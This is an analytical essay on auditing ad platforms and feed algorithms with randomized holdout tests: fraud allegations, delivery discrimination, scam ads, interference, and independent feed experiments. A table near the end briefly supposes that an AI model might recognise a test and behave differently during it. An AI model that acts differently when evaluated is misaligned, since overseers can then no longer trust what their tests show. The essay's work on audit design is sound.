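Assignment is the easiest of these to check. Suppose a platform tried 100 random splits and kept the one that put the most past buyers in the eligible group. The gap in past purchases between the groups would typically be about 2.5 standard errors, large enough to make an analyst suspicious. Burtch and colleagues, most of whom worked for Meta, found no sign of such a problem in Meta's lift tests.

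A sham test, often called an A/A test, goes further because it checks both the assignment and the counting. The platform splits people into two groups as usual but treats both the same, so any difference between them is noise or a fault. About one sham test in 20 should give a significant result at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce five or more in only about one of every 400 sets of 20 tests, so that many would suggest a fault. However, the platform knows which tests are shams and could behave differently in the real ones.

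The length of the test matters too. Google's lift results appear from the fourth reporting day, according to PPC Land, but Google sets a minimum of seven days and recommends 14. Shorter studies found up to 17% less lift when customers took a long time to buy. Stopping a test as soon as the result looks good can also exaggerate the effect. With a conventional significance test, a person who checks five times and stops at the first significant result has about a 14% chance, instead of 5%, of finding an effect that doesn't exist.

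A parallel geo experiment can reveal large errors, but not small ones. Suppose Meta's lift test finds 1,800 extra sales, give or take 400, and the shop's regional test finds 1,000, give or take 600. The gap is 800, give or take about 720 (√(400² + 600²)), so the shop has some reason to doubt that both are right. The results could still differ for innocent reasons, such as Meta not counting sales in physical stores. If Meta's figure were only 18% too high, the shop would almost certainly miss it in this comparison. But if that error came from the way Meta valued each sale, the shop could measure it exactly from its order records.

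### The claim about Meta's Shops ads

Samujjal Purkayastha, a former Meta product manager, has alleged an error of that kind in a whistleblowing claim he brought in London after losing his job in February 2025. He worked on Shops ads, which led to product pages inside Facebook and Instagram. PPC Land's *Former Meta employee alleges artificial ROAS inflation for Shops ads* reports his allegation that Meta counted shipping fees and taxes as revenue when it calculated the return on these ads. Meta left these out for its ordinary ads, and rival platforms left them out too. According to the complaint, Meta's own data scientists found in early 2024 that this had inflated the return by 17% to 19%, and without the inflation Shops ads did no better than ordinary ones.

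If a pair of shoes costs $100 and the buyer also pays $8 in tax and $10 for shipping, a platform that counts the full payment records $118. A campaign that costs $50,000 and causes 500 such purchases would bring in $50,000 of revenue, a return of 1.0, but the platform would report 1.18. The complaint concerns the return that Meta reported to advertisers, not its lift tests, but the same practice would inflate the dollar return in a lift test too. Random assignment would not prevent this, because the extra $18 would appear on every order in both groups. The percentage lift would still be correct.

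The complaint also alleges that Meta subsidized the bids of Shops ads by as much as 100% to make them appear more often. A 100% subsidy would raise the shoe ad's value in the auction from 2 cents to 4, enough to beat the 3-cent game ad. An advertiser that tested its ads during the subsidy would learn little about how they would perform after it ended. AppleInsider's *Meta accused of inflating ad results dodging Apple privacy rules*, based on a Financial Times story, reports a further allegation that Mark Zuckerberg approved $160 million for free placements during testing.

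Meta said in a statement published in Mumbrella's *‘A crack in the wall’* that allegations about the integrity of its advertising practices "are without merit" and that it had full confidence in its performance reviews. Andrew Hughes, the founder of a marketing firm, suggested to Mumbrella that the extra amounts might have come through automatically from the shop's commerce software, though he thought the decision to include them would still be mainly Meta's.

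Nobody has established whether the allegations are true. The London Central Employment Tribunal's *Mr S Purkayastha v Facebook UK Limited & others* (2025) dismissed Purkayastha's application for interim relief, a temporary order that could have given him his job back before a full hearing. The one-paragraph judgment makes no finding about advertising. His claim went ahead, and in January 2026 the official case page, the Employment Tribunal's *Mr S Purkayastha v Facebook UK Ltd and Others* (2025), still listed only that decision.

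Meta admitted to a different measurement error in 2016, according to AppleInsider. For nearly two years, it had overstated the average time people spent watching video ads by up to 80%. Advertisers later alleged in a lawsuit that the figures were as much as 900% too high, and Meta settled for $40 million. The settlement doesn't prove the larger figure, but the admission shows that a serious error in a platform's own numbers can last a long time.

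### When the ordinary system changes during the test

A platform can also affect an experiment by changing the system during the test. This happened in a study of Facebook's news feed, an optimizer that selects posts instead of ads. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly gave some consenting users a feed in reverse chronological order during the 2020 American election, while the others kept the ordinary feed. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platform and saw more political and untrustworthy content.

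The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ordinary feed in that period, and that Guess and colleagues had not reported them. Meta designed the changes to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. For part of the time, the experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with an emergency version of the ordinary one.

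To estimate how much this mattered, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on links viewed on Facebook. The share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around the time of the changes. The original study found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ordinary feed than in the chronological one, so Bagchi and colleagues conclude that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the gap.

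A rough calculation suggests that the changes do not explain the whole gap. If they cut untrustworthy content in the ordinary feed by 24% from Election Day, November 3, until the study ended 51 days later, the gap over the full 91 days would have been about 32% without them, instead of 41%. If the changes had covered the entire experiment, the gap without them would have been about 22%. These figures are illustrative because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. The 24% also comes from a before-and-after comparison, which other events around the election could have affected in either direction.

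Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their article that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues reply that this caveat is not enough, because the baseline condition changed partway through the experiment. Their objection is convincing for conclusions about the ordinary feed in other periods. But the random assignment was sound, so the experiment still gives a fair comparison of the two feeds as they were that autumn.

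Nothing in the criticism suggests that Meta made the changes to influence the study, but Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knew it was under study could adjust its algorithm to improve its image. Guess and colleagues had registered their plan in advance, but platforms do not register changes to their algorithms, and the public still doesn't know the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes. With a dated list of the changes, an analyst could compare the feeds separately before and after each major one. A balance check would not help, because the people in the two groups were alike throughout.

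### Price increases that looked like noise

Advertisers face the same problem when a platform changes its auctions. In August 2024, a federal court in Washington found Google liable for unlawfully maintaining monopolies in general search and in search text ads. Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had raised text ad prices by adjusting the auction, and that it tried to do so in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary fluctuations. Unlike the claims about Shops ads, these are findings of fact made after a trial. However, they concern prices, and the court did not find that Google had falsified measurements.

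An advertiser can see in its bills that clicks have become more expensive, but not whether Google changed the auction or rivals bid more. An experiment can't separate those causes either, because even a very precise one would show only that the ads return less per dollar. If the price rises by 5% and the ads work as well as before, a return of $2.00 per dollar falls to about $1.90. Most of the experiments that Lewis and Rao analyzed were far too imprecise to detect a drop that small. A geo experiment also can't isolate a price change that applies in every region.

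The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) therefore provides for Google to report periodically to the plaintiffs and a technical committee on changes to its text ad auction. The plaintiffs must first propose which changes the reports should cover and how often Google should submit them. For each reported change, Google must either point to a public disclosure or explain why none is necessary. The plaintiffs can challenge a disclosure they consider inadequate.

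The judgment has two gaps from an advertiser's point of view. Google must disclose any change that results from an auction experiment, but it doesn't have to report the experiment itself, which usually runs on a fraction of its traffic. A shop could therefore run a lift test without ever learning that Google was trying out different prices on some of the same searches. The court also declined to make Google give advertisers more detailed data on individual searches, so the reports could help explain a rise in prices but won't let a shop recalculate what it should have paid.

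### The tests that do not exist

A platform can avoid an unfavorable result by not offering the test. AdExchanger's *Beware The Platform Incrementality Trap* cites three unnamed industry sources who said that advertisers on Amazon previously could not create large holdout groups by city or market. Amazon has since introduced a beta program for test groups in its clean room, a service for analyzing combined data without exposing individual records. AdExchanger also reports that Meta's incrementality testing is unavailable for iOS 14 app campaigns because the modeling won't work. That may be a real technical limit, but it still leaves advertisers without a test.

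Platforms sometimes offer a weaker figure instead, such as the number of "new" customers. AdExchanger reports that they generally look back no more than a year to decide who is new. Someone who buys walking shoes every 18 months would count as new each time, and an optimizer set to maximize new customers could score very well by showing ads to these repeat buyers. The shop could correct the label by checking its own customer list, but it would still need a holdout to learn whether the ads caused the purchases.

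One advertiser told AdExchanger that TikTok's lift study reported great results at first, but that they soon faded. The advertiser thought TikTok had won easy sales from people who were new to TikTok but not to the brand. This is a weak explanation if the study assigned people at random, because existing customers would be in both the test and control groups. TikTok's ads may have persuaded the most receptive people first, leaving fewer to persuade later. The anecdote is a good reason to repeat a test, but it doesn't show that TikTok's study was biased.

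Selective publication is harder to detect. About one useless campaign in ten gets Meta's "highly conclusive" label by chance, so a company that tested 20 of them would have an 88% chance of getting at least one such result, which it could publish as a success story. Google's 50% cutoff for showing results in its reporting tab has a similar effect on a smaller scale. If many useless campaigns each recorded about 500 purchases per group, and the estimates used no prior, those that appeared in the tab would show an average of about 25 extra purchases that the ads did not cause.

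A public list of planned tests would show which results are missing. For each test, it would need to give the campaign, the outcome to be measured, the dates and the calculation, or the platform could still choose the most favorable version afterward.

### Can open code settle the matter?

Platforms have a reasonable case for running these tests themselves, because only they can withhold an ad just before it appears. An outside company could analyze the results but not run the tests.

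Google also argues that advertisers can check its tools. In a May 2026 podcast reported by PPC Land, a Google host asked why anyone should trust an advertising company that is "grading our own homework" when it uses its marketing mix model, Meridian, to recommend how to spend a budget. Katie Munro, Meridian's product manager, answered that Google had made the code public because it was not asking for blind trust. Jeff Li, an engineer, added that an advertiser's data scientists could audit every line. They can also run the model on their own computers and supply their own assumptions.

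Meridian's public code is an advantage over a secret model because anyone can, for example, look up its default assumption about returns and change it. But nobody can tell from the code whether the data entering the model are correct. If a platform supplied revenue figures that included tax, the model would calculate the wrong return even if the code had no errors. Google has built Meridian into a paid version of its Analytics service, where the model runs on Google's infrastructure. Customers of that service can still read the public code, but they have less opportunity to check each step than a team that runs the model itself.

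Independent measurement firms also have conflicts of interest. Haus, Measured and Recast sell services that look more valuable when platforms' figures seem unreliable. PPC Land notes that neither Google's studies nor the vendors' analyses disputing them are available in a form outsiders could replicate. The advertiser isn't neutral either, because a marketing manager whose budget depends on the result may prefer not to learn that the ads failed.

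In November 2025, the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB) and its European counterpart published guidelines for advertising sold by retailers and similar companies. According to PPC Land, the guidelines sort methods into four families by how well they establish causation. The weakest family includes new-customer percentages and "platform-reported incrementality", which relies on a platform's attribution instead of an independent control group. The low rating is notable because it goes against the interests of Google, Meta and Walmart, which all had staff on the task force.

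The guidelines' high rating for experiments appears to depend on the method, not on who runs the experiment, so a platform could run, count and report its own holdout and still get the top grade. The guidelines are also recommendations that a trade association can't compel a platform to follow.

The Media Rating Council, an American industry body, sets standards for measuring audiences and accredits companies after outside auditors examine how they produce their figures. Accreditation is voluntary. For lift tests, an audit like this could cover the assignment code, the log of changes to the system, and other things an advertiser never sees.

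### Dividing up the control

The platform has to carry out the random assignment, but it doesn't have to choose the random number used to make it. Meta already assigns people in each lift test using a fixed formula and a random number specific to that test. An outside auditor could choose that number after Meta had settled the formula and the list of eligible people. This would prevent Meta from trying several splits and keeping the best, and the auditor could later recompute a sample of the assignments. The auditor would also need access to delivery records to check that the platform had withheld the ads from the right people and otherwise treated both groups alike.

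The advertiser should hold the outcome data, because it knows which orders customers paid for and which they returned. Before the test, it should agree with the platform on what counts as revenue and when counting will end. Matching orders to groups means combining the advertiser's customer records with the platform's group assignments, which raises privacy problems. The two could match the data in a clean room, preferably one that neither of them runs. Amazon's beta program is a useful step, but Amazon still both provides the room and sells the ads.

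A small shop could hardly afford all this. It would be cheaper for an auditor to examine a random sample of a platform's tests each year and publish the results by type of campaign, without naming the advertisers.

The right to publish should belong to the auditor or independent researchers. The criticism of the 2020 feed study was possible only because Meta had separately given researchers data on the links people viewed, and Meta has not updated that dataset since 2022. Bagchi and colleagues say that laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act could support independent audits if governments enforce them properly. Platforms would still have good reasons to protect personal data and trade secrets. The Google judgment suggests a workable rule in which the company must justify each thing it keeps private and someone else can challenge the decision.

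## Which harms can an average hide?

Suppose an independent auditor randomly assigns people to groups, the shoe shop counts its own sales, and 20 million people take part. The test will give an unbiased and precise average, but it can still miss serious harm, because an average combines people who gained with people who lost and covers only the outcome someone chose to count.

### Gains and losses that cancel out

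If a credit card campaign leaves 99% of people $0.40 better off and the other 1% $39.60 worse off, its average effect is zero. The gains (0.99 × $0.40) and the losses (0.01 × $39.60) both average $0.396 a person. A larger experiment would only estimate the average effect more precisely.

Subgroup analysis, which compares eligible and held-out people separately within each group, can reveal the losses. This is how eBay's researchers found that search ads worked on new and occasional buyers but not on regulars. If the people who lose money are those already in debt, and the analyst knows who is in debt, a loss of $39.60 each will be easy to see. But if the analyst knows only people's ages, and the 1% are spread evenly across them, every age group will average zero.

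Smaller differences are much harder to detect. If half the people in a test are women, the estimate for women alone has about 1.4 times the standard error of the overall estimate. The estimated difference between the effects on women and men has twice the overall standard error. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the overall effect itself, and detecting a difference half that size takes 16 times as many.

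Checking many subgroups also produces false alarms. If the ads affect nobody, an analyst who checks 20 separate subgroups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect. A stricter threshold of 0.25% for each subgroup lowers that chance to about 5%, but each subgroup then needs about 90% more people to keep the same power. The test needs fewer people if the analyst names a few important subgroups before it begins.

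*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms* (Enouen, Sun and Liu, 2023) proposes a "no-worse-off" standard for judging the results. It compares each group's outcomes under an algorithm with what they would have been under a baseline, such as no algorithm at all. Auditors can use a holdout to measure that baseline without access to the algorithm's code. But the standard relies on averages within groups, so women could be no worse off on average while some women lose a great deal.

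### Job ads that women or men rarely see

An employer's lift test can produce excellent results even if the optimizer shows the job ad almost entirely to men. Random assignment puts the same share of women in both groups, and the test measures how many extra applications the ad brought in, not who saw it.

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, showed that Facebook's system could skew delivery in this way even if the advertiser treated everyone alike. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads, gave the ads they compared the same target audience, and looked at who saw them. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber job ads, 85% female for supermarket cashier ads, and 75% Black for taxi job ads. The racial makeup of the audience also varied widely among housing ads.

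Part of the cause was Facebook's prediction of who would find an ad relevant. Ali and colleagues ran ads with pictures so transparent that people saw only a white square, though a computer could still read them. Facebook delivered these ads differently depending on the hidden picture, so it was probably classifying images automatically, not just reacting to users' clicks.

An advertiser's budget also affected who saw its ads. Identical ads reached an audience that was over 55% men on a very low budget and under 45% men on a high one, which would make sense if other advertisers bid more to reach women.

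These results describe the 2019 system and the ads the researchers ran, so they don't show that every optimizer has the same problem. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, cites a later study that ran the same job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn and found significant gender bias only on Facebook. Brody formerly led the legal team behind a discrimination case against Meta.

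### Meta's attempt to balance delivery

In June 2022, Meta settled a lawsuit over discrimination in housing ads. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid the maximum civil penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS). The Justice Department expected court oversight to last until June 27, 2026. Meta also chose to apply VRS to job and credit ads.

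VRS compares two shares for each demographic group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ads that Meta showed to the advertiser's target audience in the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of displays of this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the gaps between them:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but 40% of an ad's displays go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%), or 10%. VRS then adjusts the advertiser's bids to bring the ratios closer together. For housing ads with at least 1,000 displays, the agreed targets require the variance to be at most 10% by gender in 91.7% of ads and by estimated race in 81%.

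Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that these targets can themselves hide unfairness. The targets count displays instead of people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have a variance of zero. They also give every ad equal weight. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of displays, so Meta could meet the 81% target while leaving most displays unbalanced. Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta has done this.

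They also tested VRS by running the same ads with and without a housing label, which turns VRS on. They used ads for hair products, golf, education, insurance and financial services rather than housing, because Meta can reject housing ads that lack the label. In all 18 paired tests of racial balance, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it.

That comparison makes VRS look somewhat better than it is. Outsiders cannot see the eligible ratio, so Imana and colleagues estimated it from the average delivery of the VRS ads. The raw shares don't depend on that estimate, and they also show a large change. Black users received 60–65% of the displays of a hair product ad without VRS, but 43–44% with the housing label.

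With a job or credit label, the figure was 55–60%, so the voluntary version of VRS had much less effect. This is evidence that Meta held those ads to a looser standard, but it comes from a single ad shown to three audiences.

In making audiences more balanced, VRS also reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12.0% across all 36 paired tests of race and gender. In four of the six tests of the hair product ad, it narrowed the gap partly by showing the ad less to both groups being compared. Meta pays the settlement's official reviewer, Guidehouse, and sends it totals to check. Those totals do not include costs, so Guidehouse could not have found the increase.

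### Splitting the budget by group

As an alternative, Imana and colleagues ran a separate campaign for each demographic group and split the budget between them. This reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost.

Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, criticize VRS for giving advertisers little control, though they did not test it. They tried budget splitting with a state agency that used Google ads to promote help for small businesses. In the agency's original campaign to maximize clicks, men received 55.0% of displays among people whose gender Google had inferred. Running separate campaigns with equal budgets for men and women reduced the men's share to 52.2%. Men still received more displays because women cost more to reach.

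Those campaigns also excluded everyone whose gender Google could not infer. Corpus and Koenecke ran a second version that included these people. It cost less, but men still received 54.7% of displays. The 99% interval ran from 53.3% to 56.1%, so the second version may not have reduced the imbalance.

An employer could not copy the agency's method, because platforms do not let American advertisers target housing, job or credit ads by gender. The platform would have to split the budget itself.

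Wrong labels can also make delivery look fairer than it is. If men receive 60% of displays but the platform mislabels the gender of one person in five, the measured share will be 56%. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* examines how such errors affect audits that compare pairs of ads.

### What outside tests can prove

Test ads run by outsiders have persuaded some European authorities. Dotto reported for CNN that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled against Meta in February 2025 because Facebook showed ads for "typically female professions" mainly to women. The nonprofit Global Witness had run the tests. According to Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*, the institute accepted that the tests established a presumption of indirect discrimination.

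France's rights watchdog made a similar finding in October 2025, and Meta rejected it, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads* reports that the watchdog recommended changes within three months.

In a Washington, D.C., lawsuit, the Equal Rights Center alleges that Meta steers ads for for-profit colleges to Black users and ads for public colleges to white users. A judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2025, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*, but did not decide whether the allegations were true.

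Even a perfectly balanced job ad does not guarantee fair hiring. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes an analysis of over 100 hiring experiments, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. The analysis found substantial further discrimination after the invitation to interview. A test of ad delivery covers a stage before that invitation, so it cannot detect this discrimination.

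### Ads that pay the advertiser and harm the buyer

A fraudster could run a lift test and get an excellent result. If $10,000 of ads causes 100 people to lose $500 each, the ads bring in $50,000, an incremental return on ad spend of 5. The calculation is correct, but it counts the victims' losses as the advertiser's revenue.

In a November 2025 story that appears in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described internal Meta documents about ads for scams and banned goods. Late in 2024, Meta projected that these ads would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. In one document, Meta estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day.

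The documents also show how Meta's ad optimizer could make the harm worse. It tries to match ads to people's interests, so people who click on scam ads are likely to see more. Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices, which reduced the number of scam ads but earned Meta more from each one that ran.

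Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave a selective view and the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. Stone did not provide a corrected figure. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025.

The projection may well be too high, but a quarter of it would still be $4 billion a year. None of that harm would appear in an ordinary lift test, because a legitimate advertiser has no reason to measure what other companies' ads do to its customers.

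An overseer can fix part of this by counting harmful outcomes as well as sales. Meta did something similar when it tested higher prices for suspected scammers. According to Stone, the testing showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. But reports are a weak measure because people may stop filing them if nobody responds. Surveys or bank records of fraud would be better, but linking bank records to test groups raises serious privacy problems. A regulator or independent auditor would also have to choose the outcomes, since the advertisers causing the harm would not volunteer to measure it.

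### Habits that take months to form

Suppose Google puts more ads on its search pages and clicks on ads rise by 6% in the first few weeks. If the extra ads are poor, users may gradually learn to ignore all ads. Once they are 8% less likely to click on each ad, total clicks will be about 2.5% lower than before the change (1.06 × 0.92 ≈ 0.975). A two-week test would measure only the initial rise, so its result would support the change.

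*Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), a paper from Google, explains how to measure this learning. One group of users gets the new ads for months while another gets the usual ones. Google then shows both groups the same ads, so any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what people learned earlier. Another version compares people who have had the new ads for months with people who get them for only a day.

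"Focusing on the Long-term: It's Good for Users and Business" (2015) found that people became more likely to click on ads after seeing or clicking on good ones, and less likely after bad ones. An ad's quality included the quality of the page it led to. Google's researchers used the results to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements. Google then gave ad quality more weight in its search auction and halved the number of ads in its mobile search results.

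In this rare case, a better experiment led a platform to show fewer ads. But the experiment still measured clicks, so it would not reveal harm from ads that people were happy to click on.

Later experiments ran for much longer. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2018) varied how many ads almost 35 million listeners of the Pandora music service heard over 21 months. People who heard more ads listened less. The effect was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have found.

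Facebook permanently withholds ads from 0.5% of its users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked at Meta, used this holdout in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. They measured how much 53,166 people would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. The median amount did not differ significantly between users with and without ads, and the researchers could rule out that ads lowered Facebook's value to the typical user by more than about 10%. But a median would hardly change if a few people lost their savings to scam ads.

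### When the test affects the held-out people too

A holdout test relies on the assumption that showing ads to one group does not change what happens to the other. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference, and it can make an effect look much larger or smaller than it is.

Suppose a platform tries a new bidding system on half of its users. An advertiser has $1,000 a day, which the old system split evenly between the two halves. The new system spends faster, so it uses $600 on its half before the budget runs out and leaves $400 for the other. The test shows 50% more revenue from the new system. If all users got it, the advertiser would still spend $1,000 and the platform would earn nothing extra.

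In *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design*, Liu, Mao and Kang (2020), who worked at LinkedIn, proposed splitting every advertiser's budget between the two test groups before the test, so neither group can take money from the other. In experiments on two real marketplaces, they found that competition between the groups could bias an ordinary test by up to 230% of the true effect.

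Auctions cause a similar problem when two versions of an ad bid for the same people. Imana and colleagues avoided it by assigning separate audiences to the versions with and without VRS. The two versions then faced different competitors, so the researchers repeated every comparison with three pairs of audiences. Corpus and Koenecke instead ran their campaigns at alternating times.

Effects can also spread between friends or shops. If all 1,000 of the shoe shop's extra sales came from a rival, the shop's own test would correctly show a gain, but people would have bought no more shoes overall. Running the test on whole towns instead of individual people, and recording sales at every shop, would reveal this. But no holdout can measure an effect that reaches everyone, such as the effect of Google's increases in ad prices.

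### One extra victim per million people

Suppose one person in 10,000 would suffer a serious fraud in a given year anyway, and an ad system adds one more case per million people. There would be about 1,000 cases among 10 million held-out people and about 1,010 among 10 million eligible people.

Each count would typically vary by about 32 through chance, and the difference between them by about 45 (√2,000), so the experiment could not reliably detect the 10 extra cases. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the same increase in the fraud rate would need about 1.6 billion people in each group. Yet if the system reached a billion people, it would cause about 1,000 extra frauds a year.

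Complaints can reveal such harms with much less effort, because a victim can often identify the ad or account responsible. An investigator can then trace the cause of one case without comparing millions of people. Rare harms are also easier to detect if they would otherwise never happen, since 10 cases in one group and none in the other would be strong evidence.

Complaints help only if someone acts on them. The reporting that the Pulitzer Prizes honored describes how hijackers used a Canadian air force recruiter's Facebook account to promote a cryptocurrency scam. The recruiter estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account down. A former colleague lost C$40,000, and at least four other military colleagues lost money. Meta declined to comment.

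This scam used a stolen account instead of a paid ad, but it shows how a complaint system can fail. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96%.

An overseer could audit the complaint system by checking a random sample of valid reports by hand. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate, to within about five percentage points, the share that Meta handled correctly. This would combine case inspection with an aggregate measure, and would require far fewer people than an experiment on the harm itself.

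### Where better tests stop helping

| Problem | Better aggregate test | What else an overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses cancel out | A few subgroups named in advance | Complaints from people who share no recorded trait |
| Some groups rarely see an ad | Paired ads, with results by group | Access to the system to find the cause |
| The test counts only sales | Surveys, fraud losses and other harms | Case inspection to find harms nobody thought to measure |
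| Effects build up slowly | A holdout lasting months or years | Complaints while the test is still running |
| The groups affect each other | Separate budgets or whole regions | Access to budget and auction records |
| The harm is very rare | Usually none that is large enough | Complaints and investigation of each serious case |

Some wrongs also do not depend on an average. In *Henderson v. United States* (1950), a railroad had reserved ten dining tables for white passengers and one for Black passengers, who had to wait for that table even if others were free. As Brody recounts, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the railroad could not justify refusing a passenger service on the ground that "on the average, persons like him are served". To apply that principle, a court needs to know what happened to the particular person, which an aggregate test cannot show.

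Individual cases can also reveal a fault in what an experiment measures. Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, including offers of fake concert tickets. Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its rules, while the rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". An experiment that counted only violations of those rules would have missed most of these scams, however many people took part. After seeing the examples, Meta could have widened its definition and run an experiment that counted such scams.

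## Do these methods work for automated systems outside advertising?

Holdouts have blind spots, but they are easier to run in advertising than almost anywhere else. An ad platform makes millions of similar decisions, and a shop can count the resulting sales. Each decision matters little, so withholding ads at random does little harm. Showing an ad to one person usually has little effect on what another person buys. The optimizer also tends to treat people the same way whether or not they are in a test, because it has no information about the test or its objective doesn't reward using it.

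Other automated systems meet some of these conditions and fail others.

| Condition | Social media feeds | Loans, jobs and benefits | AI assistants and agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar decisions | Yes | Yes, at large organizations | Yes for short chats, less so for long tasks |
| A countable outcome | Clicks are easy to count, but attitudes need surveys | Lenders see repayment only for approved loans | Approval is easy to count, but good advice is not |
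| Low stakes per decision | Usually | No | Sometimes very high |
| An action that can be withheld | Yes, the ranking | Often not | Yes, a new model or tool |
| Little interference | No, because people share posts | No, if jobs or funds are limited | Less when agents share systems |
| No reaction to the test | Doubtful if the platform knows | Doubtful if a company can spot an auditor | Doubtful if a model can spot a test |

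### A year without changes to the feed

Social media feeds are the systems most similar to ad systems. An optimizer ranks posts largely by how likely each person is to click, comment or keep watching, and the platform can easily give a random group a different ranking.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, a 2025 report by researchers and industry and policy experts, proposes requiring platforms to run long tests of this kind. Platforms would continuously exempt some users from design changes for 12 months or more, publish the aggregate results, and let an independent third party audit the experiments. The report argues that platforms currently reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, which can be a poor guide to what users value in the long run.

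A year-long test could detect slow effects, but it would compare this year's feed only with last year's. If last year's feed already made people angrier, it would affect both groups and the test would show no difference. To measure the effect of the whole ranking system, a platform would need another group without personalized ranking.

Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the gaming platform Roblox, describe another difficulty with testing ranking models, which learn from users' behavior. During a test, much of that behavior comes from people using the existing system, so a new model may perform differently once everyone has it and it learns from behavior it has influenced.

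### Feed experiments without the platform's help

Outsiders can run some feed experiments themselves. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,256 X users who installed a browser extension during the 2024 American presidential campaign. When a participant opened the feed, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server, where a language model identified those that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. The extension moved these posts down for some participants and inserted more of them for others, while control groups kept X's own order.

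In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, a 2024 draft, researchers altered people's feeds for seven days. On a 100-degree scale, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The two results are consistent with each other, but both 95% intervals only just exclude zero.

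In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the technique to Facebook, Reddit and X together, testing five alternative rankings on 9,386 people over six months. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. A simple comparison without earlier surveys would need about 21,500 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, which is a lot for researchers to recruit but very few for a platform.

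People with the new rankings spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X. They also reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms.

The extension had no effect on phones, where participants still saw the ordinary feed. Everyone else's feed also stayed the same, so the experiment could not show how people would change what they post if a platform adopted a new ranking for all its users. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, but they could not test this.

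Both of these experiments tested alternatives to the platforms' rankings. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own ranking. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so the researchers randomly assigned American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the study.

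Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithm made their political views more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on an overall index. The share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from about 20% to 25%. But switching off the algorithm for people who already used it had no significant effect on their views.

Gauthier and colleagues think this happened because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, and people keep following them after it is switched off. They found that switching the algorithm on increased the number of people following such accounts, and switching it off did not reduce that number. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

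If the explanation is right, an ordinary holdout could miss an optimizer's most lasting effects. A platform that switches off its ranking for existing users may find no change in their views, even if the ranking altered those views years earlier. In the 2020 Facebook feed study, researchers switched off the algorithm for existing users and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. A better test would hold out new users from the day they join.

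Because Gauthier and colleagues ran their study independently of X, they relied mostly on participants' own reports of which feed they had used, and X could have changed its algorithm during the study without the researchers knowing.

### What European law lets researchers obtain

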